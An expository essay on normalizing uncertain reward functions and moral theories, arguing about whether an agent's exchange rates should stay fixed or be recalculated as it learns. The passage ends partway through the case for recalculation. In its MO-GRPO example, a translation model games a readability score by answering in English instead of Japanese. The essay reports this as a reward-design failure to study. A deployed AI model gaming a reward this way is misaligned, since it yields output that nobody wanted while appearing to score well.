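# Fixed or revised scales: dynamic consistency when an agent learns which reward function is right

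## Why candidate reward functions need a common scale

A reward function assigns a number to each course of events that an agent might bring about, and the agent acts to make that number large. Engineers use reward functions in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and feedback. Moral philosophers similarly use theories that score each option by its choice-worthiness, which is how much reason there is to choose it. In both fields, the agent can be unsure which function is correct. A household robot may be switched on without being told whether its job is cooking or cleaning. A person may be undecided between two theories of what makes one population better than another.

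The usual proposal for an agent unsure which reward function is correct is to use a weighted average. Each function that might be correct is a candidate, and the agent's credence in a candidate is the probability it assigns to that candidate being correct. The agent multiplies each candidate's score for an option by its credence in that candidate, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest sum. Philosophers call this maximizing expected choice-worthiness. People reason the same way about the weather, where losses from rain and sunshine already come in one unit, but two candidate reward functions usually share no unit.

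### A reward function has no unit of its own

Let $R$ be the total reward of a plan. Multiply every total by a positive number $a$ and add a constant $b$. The expected value of $aR + b$ is $a$ times the expected value of $R$, plus $b$, so whichever plan came out ahead before still comes out ahead. Mathematicians call this change a positive affine transformation, and two functions related in this way express the same preferences. (The constant has to go on the total. If the agent controls how long a task lasts, a bonus added to every step would pay it to dawdle.)

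A single reward function therefore does not measure the absolute size of a gain. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) point out that two people's utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka.

Now take the instruction "half $R_1$, half $R_2$". Someone else may write the first candidate as $100R_1$, which expresses exactly the same preferences. The instruction then yields $50R_1 + \frac{1}{2}R_2$, which can rank the options quite differently. Until somebody fixes the units, the instruction has no definite content. The constants do no harm, since they raise the sum for every option equally. What the agent lacks is one positive multiplier for each candidate, its scale $k_i$. With the scales in place the agent maximizes

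$$p_1 k_1 R_1 + p_2 k_2 R_2 + \dots$$

where $p_i$ is the credence in candidate $i$. For two candidates only the product of $p_1/p_2$ and $k_1/k_2$ affects the choice. The ratio $k_1/k_2$ is the exchange rate between them, and doubling it has the same effect on behaviour as doubling the odds that the first candidate is correct.

A theory with very little credence can determine an agent's choice if its values are large enough. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, considers an agent that strongly favours average utilitarianism, which values a population by its average wellbeing, and gives a little credence to total utilitarianism, which values it by the sum. The agent can create one very happy person or a thousand less happy ones in an otherwise empty universe. If the credences are 0.99 and 0.01, and wellbeing is 10 for the single person and 1 for each of the thousand,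 the single person scores 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 10. The thousand score 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1000 = 10.99, so the agent creates them. Armstrong then adds a third theory, which multiplies average wellbeing by two to the power of the population, and a third option with ten thousand people. Two to the power of ten thousand has more than three thousand digits, so the third theory determines the choice at any credence a person could write down in ordinary decimals.

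Theories can be put on a common scale by finding a case on which they agree, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on the case chosen. If average and total utilitarianism agree about worlds with one inhabitant, the total view dominates nearly every real decision, because real decisions involve billions of people. If they agree about worlds with 10<sup>100</sup> inhabitants, the average view dominates instead.

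Reward designers face this problem too, often without noticing. In *Reward function learning: the value function*, Armstrong describes a robot whose job might be cooking or washing. It earns ½ for each of two pizzas cooked under one candidate, ½ for one mud splatter washed under the other, and loses 1/20 for each turn it stays active under either. The best plan earns 0.95 if cooking is the job and 0.45 if washing is. At equal credences, a robot with time for only one of the two would cook, but it would wash if the whole washing reward were multiplied by ten. Assigning ½ to both a pizza and a splatter had therefore already set an exchange rate between the candidates. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, describe the same hazard with one theory expressed in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", where the second gets undue weight only because of its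 units.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. Their starting method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), adds the scores and then compares each sampled translation with the others in its group. Readability varied more between samples, so it dominated the sum. One model stopped writing Japanese and answered in English, which scored well for readability because it contains no difficult Japanese words. In the example given, its answer scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. When the team divided each score by its standard deviation before adding them, the model wrote in Japanese again and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. On the full test set, a separate judge model preferred the GRPO version of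 this model to the untrained one in 35.6% of comparisons, and the rescaled version to the untrained one in 68.8%.

Their mathematics explains the failure. When the training signal is the sum of two uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with it equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the sum's. Standard deviations of 1 and 5 give correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98. Rescaling the rewards to equal standard deviations makes both correlations about 0.71. The two scores measured goals the designers wanted to achieve together, whereas candidate reward functions are rival guesses about one goal, but the sum behaves the same way. Both scores lay between 0 and 1 in the reported results, so similar-looking units did not prevent the failure.

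### Min-max, mean-max and variance normalization

A normalization is a rule that computes each scale from the candidate's own scores. Usually it sets $k_i = 1/N_i$, where $N_i$ is some measure of how widely the scores vary, the candidate's spread. Three choices of spread recur in the literature:

- Min-max normalization uses the best score minus the worst.
- Mean-max normalization uses the best score minus the average.
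- Variance normalization uses the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

All three cancel the arbitrary units, because multiplying a candidate by 100 also multiplies its spread by 100. However, they give different results. Suppose a robot has four plans for the day, gives credence 1/3 to a cooking reward and 2/3 to a cleaning reward, and weights the plans equally when it takes averages.

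| Plan | Cooking reward | Cleaning reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: cook dinner and wipe up | 4 | 10 |
| B: cook a smaller dinner and clean more | 3 | 13 |
| C: clean the whole flat and cook nothing | 0 | 20 |
| D: cook dinner and leave a mess | 4 | 0 |

Summing the raw numbers favours C. Writing the cooking reward in units ten times finer makes the sum favour A. With normalized scores the notation no longer matters, but the rule does:

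| Rule | Spread, cooking | Spread, cleaning | Exchange rate | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 4 | 20 | 5.0 | B |
| Mean-max | 1.25 | 9.25 | 7.4 | A |
| Variance | 1.64 | 7.19 | 4.4 | C |

The exchange rate is the number of cleaning points that one cooking point is worth. Moving from B to A gains one cooking point and loses three cleaning points. Since the cleaning reward is twice as likely to be correct, the move is worthwhile only if the rate exceeds 6. Moving from B to C loses three cooking points and gains seven cleaning points, which is worthwhile only if the rate is below about 4.7. The three rules happen to give rates on different sides of these thresholds. Three of the four cooking scores are near the top of their range, so the mean-max spread is small and cooking gets a large multiplier.

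Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) interprets the spreads as the most utility that someone who cares only about one candidate would sacrifice to control the decision. For min-max, the decision would otherwise go to a nemesis who wants the worst outcome by that candidate's measure. Someone who cares only about cooking would sacrifice up to 4 points to displace the nemesis, and someone who cares only about cleaning would sacrifice up to 20. For mean-max, the choice would otherwise be random, and the amounts are 1.25 and 9.25. Dividing each candidate's utility by the corresponding amount makes control of the decision worth exactly one on every candidate's scale.

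Variance normalization does not fit this reading, as Armstrong notes, because it depends on squares. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues instead defend it with a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. A theory that scores all options alike has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. If this is ordinary straight-line distance, with one dimension for each option, it is proportional to the standard deviation. Equal influence then requires equal variance, which amounts to comparing theories by z-scores. Other distance measures yield other rules, including min-max.

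They also argue from cases, such as a person who gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion happy lives down to ten billion lives of agony. Under min-max normalization, one lie is as grave on the first view as the worst of those outcomes is on the second, so this person must not lie to a murderer to save their family. The verdict would be the same if their credence in the ban were 0.000001%. Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the same three authors, found min-max the best behaved formally and mean-max the most appealing. He reports that their joint work found no rule clearly superior in every way. The paper's own case for variance normalization is tentative.

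### What the spread ranges over

Plan D does no better than A on cooking and far worse on cleaning, so no robot with these credences would pick it. But D sets the bottom of the cleaning scale, and removing it lowers the min-max exchange rate from 5 to 2.5, the mean-max rate from 7.4 to 3.4, and the variance rate from 4.4 to about 2.5. All three rules then recommend C, so they disagreed only because the list included a plan that none of them would recommend.

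A rule's comparison set is the set of options or plans over which it computes the spread, and authors have chosen very different ones. Armstrong uses all the deterministic policies the agent could follow, since those are what it controls. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish narrow accounts, which use only the options in the present decision, from broad ones, which use every decision the agent might face, weighted by how probable each was at the outset. They prefer broad accounts, partly because these allow a decision to matter more to one theory than to another. For example, whether to tell a lie may matter much more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian. They concede that broad accounts are much harder to apply.

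Ecoffet and Lehman observed that earlier work on variance normalization did not define what to take the variance over when choices come in sequence. They take it across the actions available in each state and average it over the states the agent meets under its policy. Ichihara and colleagues use a small group of outputs sampled for one prompt, so the scales change from prompt to prompt. Mean-max and variance normalization also need weights on the options in the set. With equal weights, adding a duplicate option changes both normalizations but not min-max.

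### Three things evidence can be about

With all four plans open and min-max scales, the robot chooses B. It then finds a note from its owner that would be twice as likely if cooking were the job. The note is evidence about which candidate is right, so Bayes' rule raises the credence in cooking from 1/3 to 1/2, and the robot switches to A. The spreads stay the same because the plans' scores have not changed.

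Suppose that, instead of the note, the robot learns that plan D is impossible. This is evidence about which options are attainable, not which reward is correct, so the credences stay at 1/3 and 2/3. But if the robot recomputes the cleaning spread, the spread shrinks and the robot chooses C instead. News about how well a plan would turn out works the same way, since it changes a candidate's expected score for that plan and possibly the candidate's best, worst or average score.

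Evidence about the size of a candidate's units is harder to account for. The owner might say that a missed dinner, if the job is cooking, would be a far greater loss than a dirty flat, if the job is cleaning. This is evidence about the exchange rate between the two candidates' units, but it changes neither the probability that the job is cooking nor the numbers in the table. A normalization rule cannot use it, because the rule has already derived the exchange rate from the candidates' spreads.

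The owner's remark can be evidence of how theories really compare only if a true comparison exists. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list three things a normalization might do: describe the true comparison, replace it with a fairer one for making decisions, or supply a common scale where no true comparison exists.

A single observation can inform an agent about both what it can do and which reward function is right. If a robot finds that the oven is broken, it can't carry out its plans to cook, and the broken oven may also be evidence that nobody bought the robot to cook.

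### Plans, dynamic consistency and separability

When an agent makes choices over time, changing the scales can make its later choices conflict with its earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem as a series of choices that serves a person badly even though each choice, on its own, seems well suited to that person's concerns.

Theorists draw such problems as decision trees, in which the agent chooses at some branch points and chance determines the outcome at others. Lotito reviews the vocabulary in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice point it may reach. Dynamic consistency requires that the plan the agent judges best at the start still seem best to it at each later point the plan reaches. The agent can still act on what it learns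 without changing its plan, because a plan can include conditions, such as "If there is a note, cook; otherwise clean."

Siniscalchi (2010) defines dynamic consistency in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*. If a course of action is optimal at some decision point, by the preferences held there, it must also be optimal from the viewpoint of any earlier point. The converse holds wherever the later point had a positive chance of being reached. An agent meets this requirement if it maximizes expected utility, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and keeps its preferences otherwise unchanged. The consistency proof for fixed scales is based on this.

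The other requirement is separability, which Lotito takes from the philosopher Edward McClennen. At any point in the tree, the agent should choose as it would if the tree began there, ignoring options it can no longer reach. Siniscalchi's example is an urn of amber, blue and green balls. If the ball drawn is green, the agent collects a prize and the game ends. If not, the agent bets on amber or blue. A Bayesian who knows the urn's contents bets on whichever of the two colours is more common, regardless of the size of the prize for green.

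Normalized scales can make the two requirements conflict in a tree with only two steps. Suppose the robot decides at noon whether to begin plan D and, if it doesn't, picks one of A, B and C in the evening. At noon all four plans are available, the min-max exchange rate is 5, and the best plan is to skip D and carry out B in the evening. By evening D is no longer available. If the robot recomputes its scales over the remaining three plans, the rate becomes 2.5 and it chooses C.

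The robot violates dynamic consistency because it has abandoned its plan even though it learned nothing in the meantime and everything went as expected. It does satisfy separability, because the same rule would have picked C if someone had switched the robot on that evening with only A, B and C available. A robot that keeps the noon scales satisfies dynamic consistency but violates separability. It carries out B as planned, but it prefers B to C partly because of a messy dinner that it can no longer cook.

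By evening, the owner's note has raised the robot's credence in cooking to 1/2, and D has dropped out of the comparison set. A robot that keeps the noon scales chooses A, while one that recomputes the scales over the three remaining plans chooses B. The two robots act differently even though they agree about the evidence, the credences and what each plan would achieve. Should new evidence change only the credences, or the scales too?

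Much of the work on combining reward functions does not address whether the common scale should change as the agent learns. Armstrong's axioms assume that the agent never receives evidence about its values, so its credences over utility functions never change. Ecoffet and Lehman also hold credences constant, and leave to later research how an agent could revise them from experience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues come closest in a footnote, where they tie the weights on options to the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it held before any evidence, so that the normalization stays fixed as the agent learns. They warn that if the weights changed with the evidence, the agent could be required to choose one option while knowing that it would later wish it had chosen another. They consider this a serious drawback, but add that a reader willing to accept it can keep the rest of their argument.

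## The case for fixing the scales at the outset

An agent that keeps its scales fixed and updates its credences by Bayes' rule never has reason to abandon the plan it judged best at the start. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and works for any constant scales, however they were chosen.

### Why the best plan stays best

Let $P_i(h)$ be the probability that the agent will see history $h$ under a given plan if candidate $i$ is correct. Let $E_i[R_i]$ be the plan's expected reward by that candidate's measure, again supposing the candidate correct. At the start, the plan is worth

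$$V_0 = \sum_i p_i k_i E_i[R_i].$$

Now pick any later moment. Exactly one history will have occurred by then, so each expectation is an average over the possible histories:

$$E_i[R_i] = \sum_h P_i(h)\, E_i[R_i \mid h].$$

Bayes' rule sets the later credence at $p_i(h) = p_i P_i(h)/P(h)$, where $P(h)$ is the agent's overall probability of the history. So $p_i P_i(h)$ equals $P(h)\,p_i(h)$, and substituting this into the first line gives

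$$V_0 = \sum_h P(h) \Big[ \sum_i p_i(h)\, k_i\, E_i[R_i \mid h] \Big].$$

The bracketed term is the value the agent will assign to the plan once $h$ has happened. The plan's initial value is therefore the average of its later values, weighted by the probability of each history.

The agent's actions after $h$ affect only the bracket for $h$, not the chance of reaching $h$ or the value of any other branch. If another continuation scored higher after $h$, putting it into the plan would raise $V_0$ too, so the original plan would not have been the best. Conversely, if an agent builds a plan by choosing the best option at each of the last choice points, then at the ones before, and so on back to the beginning, no other plan will score higher at the outset.

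Take the robot with four plans for its day, credence 1/3 in cooking, and min-max scales that make one cooking point worth five cleaning points. Suppose it knows at noon that its owner may leave a note, with probability 0.6 if the job is cooking and 0.3 if the job is cleaning. The chance of a note is then 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.4. A note would raise the credence in cooking to 1/2, and the lack of one would lower it to 2/9. Measured in cleaning points, the plans would then be worth:

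| Plan | With a note | Without a note |
|---|---|---|
| A: cook dinner and wipe up | 15.0 | 12.2 |
| B: cook a smaller dinner and clean more | 14.0 | 13.4 |
| C: clean the whole flat and cook nothing | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| D: cook dinner and leave a mess | 10.0 | 4.4 |

The robot will choose A if it finds a note and C if it doesn't, and the average of those two values is 15.3. This plan has an expected cooking score of 2.4 if the job is cooking and an expected cleaning score of 17 if the job is cleaning, so its value calculated at noon is 1/3 × 5 × 2.4 + 2/3 × 17, which is also 15.3. Plan B, which is best for a robot that expects no news, is worth only 13.7.

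The proof requires only that the exchange rates between the scales stay constant, not the scales themselves. If the agent multiplies every scale by the same positive number after some history, its ranking of the continuations stays the same. The proof also assumes that the agent's actions do not affect which candidate is correct. Otherwise the starting credences would depend on the plan.

### A change of scale acts like evidence

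After history $h$, candidate $i$ enters the decision with weight $p_i(h)k_i$. For two candidates, Bayes' rule splits the ratio of these weights into three factors:

$$\frac{p_1(h)\,k_1}{p_2(h)\,k_2} = \frac{p_1}{p_2} \times \frac{P_1(h)}{P_2(h)} \times \frac{k_1}{k_2}.$$

The relative weight an agent gives two candidate reward functions is the product of the prior odds, the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the evidence is under one candidate than under the other) and the exchange rate between their scales. Changing the exchange rate therefore has the same effect on behaviour as receiving evidence.

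Suppose an agent starts with even odds on $R_1$ and $R_2$ and equal scales, then sees evidence that favours $R_1$ by 3 to 2. With fixed scales, $R_1$ now gets one and a half times the weight of $R_2$. If $R_1$'s spread has meanwhile doubled and the agent recalculates the scales, $R_1$'s scale halves and the effective odds become 3:4. The agent still believes $R_1$ is more likely, with credence 0.6, but it acts like an agent with the old scales and a credence of 3/7 in $R_1$. It behaves as though it had also seen evidence twice as probable under $R_2$ as under $R_1$.

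Something similar happened to the robot that recalculated after losing plan D. The loss halved its exchange rate, but the owner's note had doubled the odds on cooking. The two changes cancelled out, so the robot kept to plan B.

Only the product of credence and scale affects a choice, so nobody can infer an agent's credences from its choices at one moment. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. It arises when the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world it occurs in, as the value of a hike depends on the weather. Dreze (2015), in *Subjective expected utility with state-dependent but action/observation-independent preferences*, writes of the probabilities and utility units in standard models that "only their products matter to decisions."

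Hypothetical questions can separate a person's credences from the exchange rate between theories. Riedener (2021) imagines someone unsure whether human welfare or animal welfare has value. The person judges that if the probabilities were 1/3 and 2/3, hurting a human and hurting an animal equally would be equally bad. A unit of human welfare on the first theory must then be worth two units of animal welfare on the second. The person also judges that, in the actual case, hurting a human is as bad as hurting an animal twice as much. With that exchange rate, the person's actual credences must be 1/2 each. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, prove a related result using hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world.

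Evidence should change an agent's credences but not its scales, even though behaviour can't distinguish the two. The likelihood ratio determines how far the evidence should move the product of credence and scale, however the agent first divided that product between them. In the example above, the ratio of weights should grow by a factor of 3/2 whether the agent began with even odds and equal scales or with odds of 1:4 and an exchange rate of 4. Recalculating the scales would change the ratio by a further amount that the evidence does not explain.

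The likelihoods also distinguish uncertainty about a reward from a settled mixture of rewards. An agent told to maximize $\frac{1}{2}R_1 + \frac{1}{2}R_2$ could read the halves as credences, or as the importance of two goals it should pursue together. Both readings lead to the same behaviour as long as the agent expects no evidence about which reward is correct, but to different behaviour once it can learn. In a settled mixture there is no fact about which reward is correct, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 whatever the agent observes. A robot whose job really was one-third cooking and two-thirds cleaning would follow plan B with or without a note. Fixing the scales does not turn uncertainty into such a mixture, because the weights still change with the credences.

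### Two prices for the same conditional trade

The consistency proof relies on Bayes' rule, and one well-known defence of that rule partly carries over to the scales. The defence concerns conditionalization, the policy of updating on evidence by adopting the credence one previously had in a claim given that evidence. Anyone who plans to update differently will accept a series of bets, which philosophers call a Dutch book, that loses money however things turn out. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, credits this argument to the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul Teller reported it in print in 1973.

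De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, give an example in which someone has credence 0.8 in B and 0.4 in A and B together. Their credence in A given B is therefore 0.5, but they plan to lower it to 0.4 if they learn B. A bookmaker sells them two bets at prices they consider fair: 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if A and B are both true, and 8 cents for a bet that pays 40 cents if B is false. If B is false, they collect 40 cents after paying 48. If B is true, the first bet now depends only on A, and they will sell it back for 40 cents, so they lose 8 cents either way.

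Skyrms, following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, treats the bookmaker as only a dramatic device. The underlying fault is that the person has two prices for the same thing. They can bet on A on condition that B is true, or wait to see whether B is true and bet on A only if it is. The two arrangements pay the same in every case, but the person values them differently.

Recalculating the scales causes the same fault in trades between rewards. The earlier agent has even odds, equal scales and possible evidence that would favour $R_1$ by 3 to 2. Before seeing the evidence, it values one unit of $R_1$ at 1.5 units of $R_2$ if both are delivered only when the evidence appears, so it would agree to give up 1.4 units of $R_2$ for one of $R_1$ on that condition. In this example, it also knows that $R_1$'s spread will double if the evidence appears. When that happens and the agent recalculates, it values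 a unit of $R_1$ at only 0.75 units of $R_2$, so it trades the unit back for 0.8, which leaves it with no more $R_1$ than it started with and 0.6 fewer units of $R_2$.

The betting argument doesn't prove that scales must stay fixed. The agent's credences are faultless throughout, and a defender of recalculation can say that the agent had good reason to change its betting prices because the stakes had changed. The trade also requires rewards that can be exchanged in small amounts. De Bona and Staffel add that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit only by knowing the updating plan in advance, and that the standard argument needs evidence that picks out exactly one of several mutually exclusive possibilities. A person who intends to conditionalize but fails to is safe from a guaranteed loss. The argument therefore applies to policies for changing one's mind, including a standing rule for recalculating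 scales.

Conditionalization can also be defended without relying on betting. De Bona and Staffel cite proofs that it leads to more accurate credences, in expectation, than any other updating rule. Scales can't be defended in a similar way unless there is a true exchange rate for them to match.

### What follows from unanimity

If every candidate reward function with positive credence ranks one plan above another, it seems clear that the agent should not choose the lower-ranked plan. Economists call this kind of requirement a Pareto condition, and John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that it has strong implications.

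His aggregation theorem is about people instead of reward functions. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it, there is a fixed population and a set of lotteries over outcomes. The theorem has three premises:

- The ranking of lotteries from better to worse overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- So does the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person.
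- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking is the ranking by the sum of everyone's expected utility, provided that each person's utility is measured in suitable units. By the third premise, two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on each person's expected utility. Tossing a coin to decide between two lotteries averages each person's expected utility and also averages the overall value. A function that preserves every such average must be a weighted sum plus a constant, and the third premise makes the weights positive. Rescaling each person's utility by their weight turns the weighted sum into a plain one.

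The best-known objection, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that utilities derived from choices among lotteries may not measure well-being. This matters less for reward functions, since expected reward is what the agent is trying to maximize. Greaves also mentions critics who reject the third premise because they value equality between people. It's less clear why equality between rival guesses about one reward would matter, although the principle of equal say that supports variance normalization comes close to implying that it does.

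Riedener proves a version of the theorem for uncertainty about value, with theories in place of people. The proof assumes that each theory's ranking of prospects satisfies the expected utility axioms, as does the overall ranking given the uncertainty. It also assumes a Pareto condition: if two prospects involve the same credences, and one is at least as good on every theory with positive credence and better on some, it is better overall. The overall ranking must then order prospects by their expected value across the theories, on some common scale.

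This rules out several rivals. Someone who always follows their most probable theory violates the Pareto condition when that theory ranks two options equally and another theory does not. Someone who is cautious about value and maximizes the expected square root of each theory's score violates the axioms in another way. Riedener imagines two equally probable theories and two outcomes, one worth 0 on the first theory and 31 on the second, the other worth 30 and 0. Under the square-root rule, the sure outcomes score about 2.8 and 2.7, but a coin toss between them scores about 3.9. Someone following the rule therefore prefers the coin toss to either of its possible outcomes.

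Riedener's result also bears on whether the scales may change. His overall ranking covers prospects with every possible distribution of credences, and a single set of scales has to fit them all. A change in credence alone therefore gives no reason to change the scales. Nor does a change in the available options, because in a single ranking of prospects, the comparison of B with C cannot depend on whether D is still possible. In *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020), Riedener adds an axiom of consistency between judgments made with stipulated probabilities and judgments made without them. The resulting formula separates credence from value in the term $p_iG_i$, where $G_i$ measures value according to theory $i$. This does not directly rule out adopting a new ranking tomorrow, since the theorem describes only one ranking. Covering that case requires applying the Pareto argument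 to plans that unfold over time.

### Parties who predict different things

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) reports that Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the theorem fails when beliefs differ. An agent unsure of its reward function faces a similar complication, because each candidate function may make different observations likely.

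In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what policy two parties with different beliefs should give to a machine that acts for both. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Always splitting the cake gives each 20, so both prefer the policy that depends on color.

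A policy is Pareto optimal, in Critch's definition, if no other policy gives both parties a higher expected utility. He proves that this holds exactly when some pair of constant weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ exists such that, after every history, the machine maximizes

$$w_1 P_1(h)\, E_1[U_1 \mid h] + w_2 P_2(h)\, E_2[U_2 \mid h].$$

Here $U_i$ is party $i$'s utility function, and $P_i(h)$ is the probability that party $i$ assigned to the machine's observations, given its actions. The machine evaluates each party's utility using that party's own beliefs, and it gives more weight to whichever party better predicted the observations. In the cake example, seeing red multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by nine.

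The proof treats the two parties as one uncertain agent. If the machine can choose between policies at random before it starts, the attainable pairs of expected utilities form a convex region, and every point on its outer edge maximizes some weighted sum. Critch then imagines a hidden coin that lands on party 1 with probability $w_1$. If it does, the world works as party 1 believes and the goal is to maximize party 1's utility function. Otherwise, party 2's beliefs and utility function apply. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it is optimal in this combined problem, and applying Bayes' rule to the coin produces the shifting weights.

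*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) observes that the machine's belief about the coin is its belief about which utility function is "correct". Critch calls the coin a fiction because it ties what is the case to what ought to be done. The coin need not be a fiction for an agent unsure of its reward function, since the robot's owner really did buy the robot either to cook or to clean. That agent faces the combined problem from the beginning, with $w_i$ proportional to $p_ik_i$.

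Desai and colleagues tested such an agent in a simulated grid world. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of moves would fail. In a world where moves never failed, the agent set out for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row, which are about six times as probable under the first party's beliefs as under the second's. In a world where moves could fail, the first move did, which the first party had considered impossible, and the agent headed for goal 2 permanently.

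In a Pareto-optimal policy the weights shift only by the likelihood ratio, so neither these shifting priorities nor Critch's proof that fixed weights fail supports recalculating the scales. The proof concerns a machine that keeps the same weights after the observation, whichever party predicted better. With roughly equal weights it always splits the cake, and both parties expect 20 instead of 27. In the terms used here, the machine has frozen its credences along with its scales.

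Mongin objected that unanimity like Alice and Bob's is spurious, since they favour the same policy only because their contradictory beliefs happen to cancel out. The objection matters for two people, at least one of whom is badly wrong about the sensors. It does not apply to a single agent with several candidate rewards, because the agent's probabilities under each candidate all belong to one coherent set of beliefs.

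If no constant pair of weights can account for an agent's choices across all the histories it might meet, then some other policy scores higher on both candidate reward functions. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) presents decision trees in which recalculating the scales has this result. But an agent can change its plan without any other policy being better on both candidates. The robot that planned B at noon and switched to C in the evening got the highest cleaning score available, and a constant exchange rate of 2.5 would have led it to C from the start. Dynamic consistency is therefore a stricter requirement than Pareto optimality, and the Pareto argument applies only to recalculation that leads to choices on different branches that no single pair of weights can explain.

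Critch's theorem assumes that the parties know the policy and each other's beliefs, and have finished learning from one another. It also assumes that the machine can randomize at the start and that its task has a known number of steps. An agent working alone trivially meets the first assumption, but it still has to assign a probability to every observation under every candidate reward function.

### Which constant?

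Every positive exchange rate passes these tests. If one cooking point is worth two cleaning points, the robot that may find a note cleans the whole flat whether or not it finds one. If a cooking point is worth five, the robot cooks if there is a note and cleans if there isn't. If it is worth twelve, the robot follows plan A in both cases. All three robots are dynamically consistent and follow Pareto-optimal plans, although only one of them acts differently depending on the note. Critch points out that even serving one party and disregarding the other is Pareto optimal. Riedener's theorem guarantees that some common scale exists but doesn't determine which one.

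One way to choose the scales is to apply a normalization rule once, to all the plans available at the start. Gustafsson calls this the Resolute Specification. It requires choosing a rule, but not judging how the candidates really compare. The comparison set should include conditional plans, such as "A with a note, otherwise C", which can change the exchange rate. Counting all sixteen plans that the possible note allows, with equal weights, leaves the robot's min-max and mean-max rates unchanged but raises the variance rate from about 4.4 to 4.6. The rate also depends on when the robot starts. If it were first switched on in the evening, without plan D, it would fix a min-max rate of 2.5 and keep it. Gustafsson objects that the Resolute Specification violates separability and that nothing makes the first moment special.

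The alternative is to find something that every candidate values and give it the same worth under each. Armstrong's cooking and washing robot earned ½ for each pizza if its job was cooking and ½ for a mud splatter if its job was washing, and it lost 1/20 for every turn it stayed active, whichever job it had. If a turn matters equally under both candidates, a pizza and a mud splatter are each worth ten turns (½ divided by 1/20), so the exchange rate between them is one to one. This rate does not depend on which plans are available, so a robot switched on in the evening would use the same one. An agent that sets its scales this way can satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability, which setting them by a statistic over the initial plans generally can't guarantee.

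Such a shared good is easiest to find when one theory extends another. Riedener compares a theory on which only pleasure has value with one on which beauty has value too, and the simplest assumption is that pleasure has the same value on both. He finds less guidance for someone who has long believed the pleasure theory and now leans towards a view on which lying and promise-breaking are bad in themselves. Kindness has value on both views. But if it matters little on the second, giving it the same worth on both makes a broken promise enormously bad by the standards of the first. The person would have to accept that they may have been drastically wrong all along.

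Riedener thinks the right comparison can then depend on why the person might have been mistaken. If they overrated kindness because they received little of it as a child, they should equate the two views on the badness of harm instead. He also doubts that the answer will always be exact. Breaking a particular promise may be worse than some number of hangnails and less bad than some larger number, without being exactly as bad as any number in between.

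## The case for recalculating the scales as options and stakes change

Many pairs of candidate reward functions have no shared good that could settle how they compare. An agent still has to act, so it adopts an exchange rate for each such pair. Any such rate is partly a convention, which is where the case for recalculating starts. Suppose the agent chose its scales to give each candidate a fair influence on what it does. If its options then change so much that the old scales let one candidate determine everything the agent does, keeping them defeats that purpose.

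### Equal say

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed such a rule in 2000, calling it the principle of equity among moral theories. In each decision, the agent assigns the same maximum degree of rightness to every theory's best available option and the same minimum to every theory's worst. This is min-max normalization over the available options, so the scales are recalculated whenever the options change. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares the rule to an election in which every voter scores the candidates from 0 to 10. Lockhart also appealed to democracy, where each vote counts equally however strongly the voter feels.

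Another philosopher, Andrew Sepielli, objected that equalizing the gap between best and worst is arbitrary, since one could equalize the gap between best and average instead. He also doubted that fairness is relevant, because theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If a decision is unimportant according to a theory, he argued, the agent should represent it that way.

MacAskill and colleagues agree that appealing to fairness can't reveal how two theories really compare. But they think equal say still has a role when there is no fact about how the theories compare. It then makes no sense to say that more is at stake on one theory than on the other, and the agent needs a way to choose units that favours neither. They answer the charge of arbitrariness by choosing the rule that gives the theories equal say, which they argue is variance normalization.

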